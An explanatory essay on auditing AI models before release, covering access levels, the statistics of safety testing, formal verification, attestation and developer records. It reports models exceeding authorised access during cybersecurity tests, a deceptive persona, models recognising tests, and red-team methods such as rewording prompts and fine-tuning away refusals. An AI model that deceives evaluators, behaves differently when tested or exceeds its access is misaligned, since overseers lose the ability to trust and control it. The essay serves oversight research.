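# Auditing AI systems before release: what outsiders can check, what they cannot, and the case for keeping developers answerable

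## What a pre-release audit is, and why AI systems are hard to audit

An audit is a structured examination of a system or an organisation against stated claims or standards, and it ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. Investors, for example, never see a company's books themselves, so they depend on the yearly audit of its accounts. A pre-release audit of an AI system examines a model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, before its developer (the organisation that trains the model and decides to release it) offers it to the public.

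Pre-release auditing of AI systems is new. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in January, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that full audits of the most capable models and the companies behind them did not yet exist. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September that the field had no standard for a rigorous audit. By December, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had told the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Whether a developer owes anyone an audit is a separate question, partly moral and partly legal.

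### The parts of an audit

An audit needs a claim, a standard, evidence and a conclusion. For example, a developer might claim that its new model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development." The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives this example of a safety claim in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

An auditor first has to establish what the claim means, because "cannot help" and "will not help" are different. The model might lack the relevant knowledge. It might contain the knowledge but refuse to give it when a user asks. Or it might answer, but a separate filter blocks the answer before it reaches the user. Any of these would make the developer's claim roughly true, but each can fail in a different way.

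A standard defines what counts as "useful". That presumably includes talking a novice through the laboratory step where most attempts fail, but not repeating a page from a school textbook. Somebody has to decide where to draw the line between the two, and whether the imagined user is a novice or a trained biologist. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors take their standards from regulations, industry best practice and the company's own safety policies. The last of these is the weakest, because a company can pass by setting its own standard low.

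Evidence can include test scores, company records, interviews and measurements from inside the model. It is often less clearly relevant than it seems. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure only general microbiology. A model could score well on such a test without being useful to a weapon-maker, or score badly and still supply the one step the weapon-maker was missing.

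The conclusion links the evidence to the claim and should state how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for expressing that confidence, though they considered the top two technically and organisationally infeasible for now. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. In the bioweapon case, a careful auditor might conclude only that three biologists spent forty hours with a particular version of the model, with its filters on, and got nothing beyond what a search engine would have given them, which is a much narrower claim than "the model will not help".

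Several related terms get confused with "audit". An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as two hundred scored questions about laboratory technique. It provides evidence for an audit but is not itself an audit. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation running it.) A *red-team exercise* is an evaluation in which the testers act as attackers and try to get help that the model is supposed to refuse. It resembles the older practice of penetration testing, in which a company pays hackers to break into its network, and the skill lies in combining small weaknesses rather than following a checklist. *Certification* is the issuing of a mark that says a product meets a standard. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, has long done this for companies whose customers avoid goods without a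 trusted mark. A certificate may rest on an audit, but it reduces the conclusion to a yes or a no and tends to omit the conditions.

### Who the auditors are

A developer's own staff can carry out an internal audit. They know the system better than any outsider and can start work months earlier. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes the risk of "anticipatory obedience", meaning that internal auditors may go easy on a model because they don't want to be the ones who slow their colleagues down. An external auditor, also called a third party, is a person or organization outside the developer. External auditors avoid the most direct pressure, but they depend on the developer for nearly everything they get to see.

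Governments run some of the external bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France had also set up institutes by early 2025. A government body has an advantage in the bioweapon case because some of the relevant expertise is classified. But few governments can hire and keep enough specialists to match the pace of the companies.

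Non-profit and specialist evaluators do much of the rest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a non-profit that assesses the most capable models, along with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The same few names recur because the field is small. People also move between evaluators and developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to the companies they would oversee. METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers.

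Accounting, consulting and assurance firms already have established ways to examine a client's confidential information. But traditional audits have also failed. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their auditors had signed off the accounts, and Brundage and colleagues cite those cases in warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The money in AI could create the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

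Academics also audit AI systems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs the same roles as the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Few university groups could staff such a team alone. Brundage and colleagues would have private organizations, both for-profit and non-profit, do most of the auditing, and have governments accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones.

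### How training produces a model that nobody can read

A payroll program contains a line of code, written by a person, that applies the overtime rate if hours exceed forty. An auditor can find that line, read it and decide whether it is right.

A language model has no such lines. It starts as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, with random values. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, and the model combines the text with its weights, by multiplication and addition, to guess the next word. The software compares the guess with the real word and adjusts each weight slightly to make the real word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training use different material, such as examples of good answers or scores for the model's own attempts. Refusals of dangerous requests mostly come from these later rounds. People write the training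 software and choose the data, but nobody chooses the final value of any weight. A system whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training, and not from rules a person wrote, is an *opaque learned system*.

A model is opaque even though its developer's engineers can open the file and look at every number in it. A weight of 0.0132 has no label such as "decline questions about pathogens", and what it does depends on the billions of others that the model combines it with. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, can locate some internal patterns that go with particular topics, and can change a model's behaviour by altering them. But these findings explain only part of how a model works, and researchers still can't read it as they would a program.

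So auditors rely heavily on testing, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10<sup>470</sup> possible messages of a hundred pieces. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody can fully understand a system from its inputs and outputs alone, and that testers must rely on rules of thumb to pick the inputs that matter.

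Financial accounts are easier to audit than AI systems. If a ledger shows £4,000 for laptops, the auditor can ask for the invoice and the bank statement, then count the laptops. No auditor checks every entry, but they could check any of them, and a false entry tends to lack a receipt. When a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, no comparable document shows which training examples produced the refusal, or whether a slightly different wording would undo it. Accounts also describe a past year, while a claim that a model won't help build a bioweapon covers requests that nobody has typed yet.

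Even though financial auditors can check receipts, they face what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap." The public believes that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise less than that. The gap is unlikely to be smaller for AI.

### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends on what the developer opens up.

*Black-box access* means that the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. In the bioweapon case, the auditor can play the malicious user by asking outright, asking in another language, posing as a vaccine researcher, or breaking the request into harmless-looking pieces. If any of these attempts yields useful help, the transcript proves the claim false. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it gives concrete evidence about the system being audited.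 A refusal is harder to interpret. As Casper and colleagues point out, the auditor cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system, so cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer.

*White-box access* lets the auditor inspect or alter the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input). The auditor can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on examples that answer requests instead of refusing them, which may remove its refusals. The auditor then asks the pathogen questions again. If the model gives competent instructions that weren't in the new examples, it already had the knowledge, and the developer's claim depended on the refusals.

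*Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the developer made the model and how people use it: training data, code, logs, internal test results and conversations with staff. The auditor could check whether the developer removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data, if it claims to have done so. They could also ask whether the company ran ten biology tests and reported only the three that went well. The auditor may not learn much from documents alone. Chiodo thinks that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

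Researchers use these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues treat it as separate, "outside-the-box" access. Separating them is more useful because a developer can share a model without its training history, or the history without the model. Access can also fall between black-box and white-box, as when an auditor sees the probabilities behind each word but not the model's weights. At the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and specialists disagree about how much that limit matters. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to an employee's.

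### Why "before release" is a blurred line

The phrase suggests a day on which a finished product leaves the building. AI models rarely have one.

Companies use their models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined *internal deployment* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and predicted that the most advanced systems would be used this way first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) described developers as increasingly using highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with little outside oversight. The internal version may also have fewer safeguards than the public one. An auditor who tests the public version of the bioweapon model, with its filters on, may therefore learn little about the version that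 employees have been using for months.

This is why METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case from the experience of outside evaluators, who had often received only the final checkpoint, the last saved copy of the weights, shortly before launch. It argues that testing this late could not have caught the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

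A model's abilities can also change after release. UK AISI, the British institute, lists changes that call for new testing, and several bear directly on the bioweapon claim. Web search lets a model find laboratory protocols that weren't in its training data. A longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) lets a user paste in many research papers. If the developer offers fine-tuning, customers may be able to train away the model's refusals, as the white-box auditor did. Some changes happen outside the company, as when a third party publishes new software that improves the same model's performance.

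Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They found that assessments up to the end of 2025 were mostly one-off, and that companies frequently updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them fails. For the bioweapon claim, a finding might cover one version of the model with its filters running and no connection to the web, and it would expire on the day the developer switched on search.

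## What mathematics says testing can and cannot prove

One harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, but no number of refusals proves that it can't, because an untried request might work. An auditor who sends the bioweapon model 3,000 requests for help and is refused every time has still learned something, and can calculate how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and each test is an independent draw from those requests. The model passes each test with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor doesn't know *p*, but can work out which values of *p* would make passing every test surprising. Statisticians often call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time, so the auditor solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is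 almost exactly e<sup>−*pn*</sup>, so *pn* is about −ln 0.05, or roughly 3. Passing all *n* tests would therefore be surprising if *p* were above about 3/*n*.

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent tests without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications. A surgeon whose first 60 patients all survived can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 5%.

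If the true rate were above this bound, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be far lower or even zero.

For the 3,000 refusals, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The auditor needs around 30 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10 million, which still allows about one failure a day.

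| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures still possible at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The last column multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, which is valid only if the uses are of the same kind as the tests. If all 3,000 tests were requests for help with pathogens, and only 5,000 of the day's 10 million requests are like that, the tests leave room for five failures a day, not 10,000. The total also depends on what the auditor counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which does the same multiplication, compares three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other non-refusal, and both of those plus gibberish.

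Public test sets are much shorter than 30 million questions. The largest of the eight that Kaur (2026) examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* had 2,100. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts. A clean run on AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, and a model that fails once in a thousand times would get a clean run 59% of the time. Short tests can still rule out common failures, so Kaur, who works for a security company, doesn't conclude that they are worthless. If a model fails on 1% of requests, 299 prompts are enough to catch it 95% of the time, and seven of the eight sets are that long. Nobody knows how rare catastrophic failures are, but a developer that has trained hard against them has probably made them rare enough for a short test to miss.

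### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of requests as real use, and that the system does not change. Each assumption is hard to satisfy in an AI audit.

People tend to write test prompts in families, such as one request to culture a bacterium and 24 rewordings. If the model refuses the original, it will probably refuse the rewordings too, so they add little information. Statisticians correct for this with a *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The auditor's 3,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%, though Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. Developers rarely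 publish the numbers an outsider would need to make the correction. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so outsiders can't work out how often a user would get one.

Tests also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is partly because the test writers were imitating attackers, and most real users aren't attackers. But if a model fails on every request in Welsh and the test set contains no Welsh, passing ten million tests establishes no limit on how often Welsh speakers get harmful answers.

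Deliberate misuse is harder to test for, because a person trying to build a weapon doesn't pick requests at random. They keep rewording a refused request until something works. Suppose one phrasing in 10 million gets past the model's refusals. An auditor who samples a few thousand phrasings at random will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it, by luck or with software that searches for such phrasings, can reuse it and post it online. The refusals might then fail close to 100% of the time for people who have read the post.

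This is why auditors also use red teams, who search for failures the way an attacker would. When a good red team fails to break a model, that can be much stronger evidence of safety than a clean run on a fixed list. In Kaur's made-up example, a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, with no failures, to shift the odds that far.

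A hundred attempts by one team, each building on the last, count as a single trial. The auditor has to know that the team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time, and can learn this only by testing the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models, but according to Kaur, almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

Finally, the system has to stay fixed. A developer that finds a failure will usually retrain the model to remove it. The retrained model is a different system, so strictly the auditor should start counting again from zero. A system can also behave differently because it is under test. Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure, and weakened the pollution controls the rest of the time (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025,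 *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). Language models sometimes recognise tests too. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who stays dormant until the system is certified. Theorems in cryptography also show that some deliberately planted flaws can escape detection by any auditor with a realistic amount of computing time.

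### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight-control program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just meets this standard would average about 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

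Some engineers hoped to get around this by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. But even if the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. A developer that patches one jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) after another faces a similar problem, because the easy ones are found first and the rest take longer and longer to find.

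People also hoped that redundancy would make software reliable. If three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each program fails once in a million runs, the vote fails about three times in a trillion, as long as the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. They found far more shared failures than independence would predict, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult.

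The result matters for AI because developers often put a filter behind a model. Suppose the model wrongly answers one dangerous request in a thousand and the filter misses one bad answer in a thousand. If their failures are independent, the pair fails on one dangerous request in a million. If the same odd phrasing fools both, the pair could fail on one in a thousand. An auditor can't tell which rate is right by testing the model and the filter separately. Showing that the pair fails no more than once in a million requests takes 3 million tests without a failure.

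Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by calculating how well past runs without a failure predict future ones. Suppose the engineers know nothing about the failure rate and treat every rate as equally likely. After *n* clean runs, the chance that the next *m* runs are also clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). If *m* equals *n*, that is about one half. So after 3,000 refusals in a row, the odds are roughly even that the model will handle the next 3,000 requests of the same kind without a failure. A model that gets 10 million such requests a day receives 3,000 every 26 seconds. Engineers with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could start from a more favourable assumption, but then much of their confidence would come from those reasons and not from the tests.

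Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that engineers can test much faster than people use them. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many copies at once. At ten seconds a test, a thousand copies would complete 30 million tests in three and a half days.

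The harder part is checking the answers. A biologist who judged one answer a minute would need about 250 working years to check all 30 million. Another AI model could do the judging. If it raised a false alarm once in a thousand answers, people would have to check 30,000 alarms, which is tedious but possible. Missed failures are a bigger problem, because a test that reports no failures might only mean that the judge failed to detect them. Testers also need 30 million requests that differ enough to count as independent.

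### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

One partial answer is to get more information from each test. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions the thousandth time. Recording one pass or fail per prompt doesn't show how often the model fails.

For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B took its most likely next word at every step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the same model, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An automated judge scored the answers, and even a very accurate judge will make some mistakes over that many. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% under the same judge,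 which suggests that false alarms don't explain most of the effect.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen when many more people use the model. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt and keep only the highest values. In a set of 1,000 prompts, the highest value roughly estimates the probability for the worst prompt in a thousand, and the tenth highest for the worst in a hundred. They found that the logarithm of these extreme probabilities often shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

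For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 gives a harmful output with probability 10<sup>−4</sup>, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10<sup>−2</sup>. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−1</sup>, and the worst in 100,000 has 10<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 32%. An auditor who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no harmful outputs, but this forecast would give them reason to expect many after release.

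The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect a straight line in many cases, but it doesn't guarantee one.

The forecasts were informative but often far from the true value. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability, across 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence about each dangerous substance. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with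 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

They also used 1,000 test prompts to predict the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 prompts would produce the harmful sentence. The average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword, which is closer to what an auditor cares about. The average error for the worst prompt in that experiment was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

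These experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. The test prompts and the "real" prompts also came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to refusals. So the method helps when real use differs from the test only in the number of requests, but it doesn't solve the problem of the Welsh speakers or the persistent weapon-maker.

Other methods can estimate the probability of rarer events, but only for one fixed prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of its repeated estimates on the smaller model fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. Both methods need access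 to the model's internals, so an auditor with black-box access couldn't use them. A good estimate for one prompt may not hold for another, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Proving facts about the network itself

A test covers one input at a time. *Formal verification* treats the network as a mathematical formula and tries to prove a statement about every input in some range.

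Suppose a single unit of a network computes 2*a* − *b* and outputs zero if the result is negative. If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, then the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Two lines of arithmetic establish this for infinitely many inputs. Verification software can carry such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final range lies entirely on the safe side of some threshold, this proves that no input in the starting ranges can push the output across it.

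The ranges soon become too wide to be useful. Suppose two units both output *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two units as unrelated.

An exact method has to consider each unit's positive and negative cases separately. With 300 undecided units there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Good software can discard most of them without checking each one, but not always quickly. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is *NP-complete*, so it belongs to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, if *x*, *y* and *z* are each zero or one, then 1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y* − *z*) is one when at least one of them is one,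 and zero otherwise. A network can compute this formula, so a verifier that was fast for all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

The same researchers verified networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 units. One property they checked was that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, a particular output stays below a fixed limit. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, usually to check that no tiny change to the pixels of one given picture will change its label.

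The largest language models are many thousands of times bigger than that, and size is only one obstacle. Proving that a model won't help someone build a bioweapon also requires writing "help someone build a bioweapon" as a formula about the model's output, and nobody knows how to do that. Proving something simpler, such as "the output never contains any of these forty words", would add little, because an ordinary filter can already enforce that rule and useful instructions for building a bioweapon can avoid all forty words.

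### Proving that the audited model is the released one

Even after a good audit, users have to trust that the company's servers run the model the auditor examined. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may have an incentive to swap versions, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best.

A developer can publish a fingerprint of the audited model without revealing its weights. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a cryptographic hash function computes from the model file, and changing even one weight gives a different string. An inspector who later sees the file on the company's servers can compute the string again and check whether it matches. But a customer who sends questions over the internet never sees the file, and the company could publish one model's fingerprint while running another model.

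A *zero-knowledge proof* could close that gap. It lets one party convince another that a calculation came out as claimed, without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The developer would attach to each answer a proof that the model with the published fingerprint produced it. The customer's computer could check the proof without receiving the weights. A developer could also use the method to prove a test result, for instance that the fingerprinted model refused all 520 prompts on a list. The main drawback is that producing such a proof has taken far more computing than producing the answer.

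Secure hardware is usually cheaper. Some chips have a *secure enclave*, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and the model inside the enclave and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer, producing an *attestation*. Anyone can check the signature and conclude that this particular model ran this particular test, provided they trust the manufacturer and nobody has broken into the enclave. Researchers have broken into several commercial designs.

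In principle, an enclave could also hide the auditor's questions from the developer, so that the developer couldn't train its next model on them. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tried OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions because they feared leaks. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs let the developer see everything the auditor does. An early demonstration with enclaves gave both sides more privacy, but it handled only benchmark tests and showed the auditor the model's architecture.

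Whichever method a developer uses, the fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the answers. If it covers only the weights, it would still match after the developer switched off a filter or added web search. But a fingerprint of the whole system changes with every small update, so someone has to decide each time whether the old audit still applies.

Neither method can show that the test itself was good. Even if a developer proved beyond doubt that the model on its servers is the one that refused every AdvBench prompt, the upper bound on the model's failure rate would still be about one in 174, and that bound would apply only to prompts like those in AdvBench.

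## What auditors can learn from a developer's records

Auditors who read a developer's emails, code, logs and minutes might learn how the company built a model and why it decided to release it. They might find, for example, that the company skipped a planned safety test, or that a manager approved the launch before the results came in. Auditors can't learn this by testing the model, however many prompts they send, because tests only show how the model behaves.

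### What a record can establish

Suppose the developer of the bioweapon model says that it removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data, had biologists test the model, and released it only after a safety committee judged the risk low. These are claims about past events, which usually leave records. The data team should have the filtering code and a list of the documents it removed. The testing team should have transcripts of the biologists' sessions. The committee should have dated minutes and whatever its members read before voting.

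The material the committee read can matter more than its vote. The members may have read in a one-page summary that the model gave "no significant help", while in the full results two out of ten novices completed a laboratory step with the model that they had failed without it. In that case, the auditor can learn little about the risk from the committee's approval.

Records can also show whether a company followed its own rules. Leading developers have safety policies that set thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the internal evidence it had used to decide that its Claude Opus 4 model was below its autonomy threshold. Auditors need to know which version of the rules was in force, because companies revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),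 published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

Some of what records contain would be almost impossible to find by testing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi picks out several disclosures from the August report. In one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. In another, Anthropic trained a production model directly on *misaligned* behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends).

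### How an auditor tests a record

A document doesn't prove that its claims are true, but an auditor can check them against the developer's logs. Suppose a developer's release file states that a filter checks every answer the model gives. The auditor can pick a conversation from last Tuesday and ask for the filter's log entry, with the time, score and decision. This is called *tracing*, and it helps auditors find claims with no evidence behind them. They can also start from the logs, for example with an incident that an engineer recorded in March, to find problems that the release file omits.

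Auditors cannot trace every conversation, so they sample. If an auditor draws 300 conversations at random and finds a filter entry for each, then by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that the filter skips no more than about 1% of conversations. But gaps in a safeguard tend to be concentrated in one place. If the filter is off for one group of users who produce 0.5% of the traffic, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of missing them. If the auditor instead lists every route by which people reach the model and draws ten conversations from each, they will find the gap, provided the list is complete.

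According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in the August report. A red team attacking the public version would not have discovered the gap, because the filters could have been working perfectly there.

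Missing records are harder to find than false ones. To find them, the auditor needs to compare the developer's records with a list made for some other purpose. For example, an invoice for computing time might show that the developer ran its biology test seven more times than it reported.

Preparing material for an outsider led Anthropic to discover an incident that its own search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. Staff did not notice until August 2026, when they were assembling material to share with METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then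 widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious. The wider search is reassuring, though it relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude models.

Auditors also question staff. For its 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up in writing and in calls. METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, the software used to detect bad behaviour, and what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or its supporting documents. An auditor has to take some of these answers on trust, but a developer would find it harder to excuse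 a false written answer later than an omission from a report.

### What published reports leave out

Most outsiders can't ask for logs or interviews, so they have to rely on the *model report*, or system card, in which a developer summarises its safety tests of a new model.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the companies could object before the scores became final. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but the reporting of any one test generally met far fewer. In the o3 report, one test at least partly met 11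 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. No test in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

These omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest, though the experts took a harder version of one test.

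In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, so o3 seemed no better at it. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which makes the test, later tried both models on its recommended format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but few readers would have guessed that the improvement could fail to show up in that format.

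None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, even though Anthropic's report relied partly on a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons. Readers couldn't tell whether answering those questions required facts or a plan. No report gave full details of elicitation, which is testers' efforts to bring out a model's full abilities, so a low score might reflect a weak model or too little effort by the testers. No report specified concretely what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or too little for a useful comparison.

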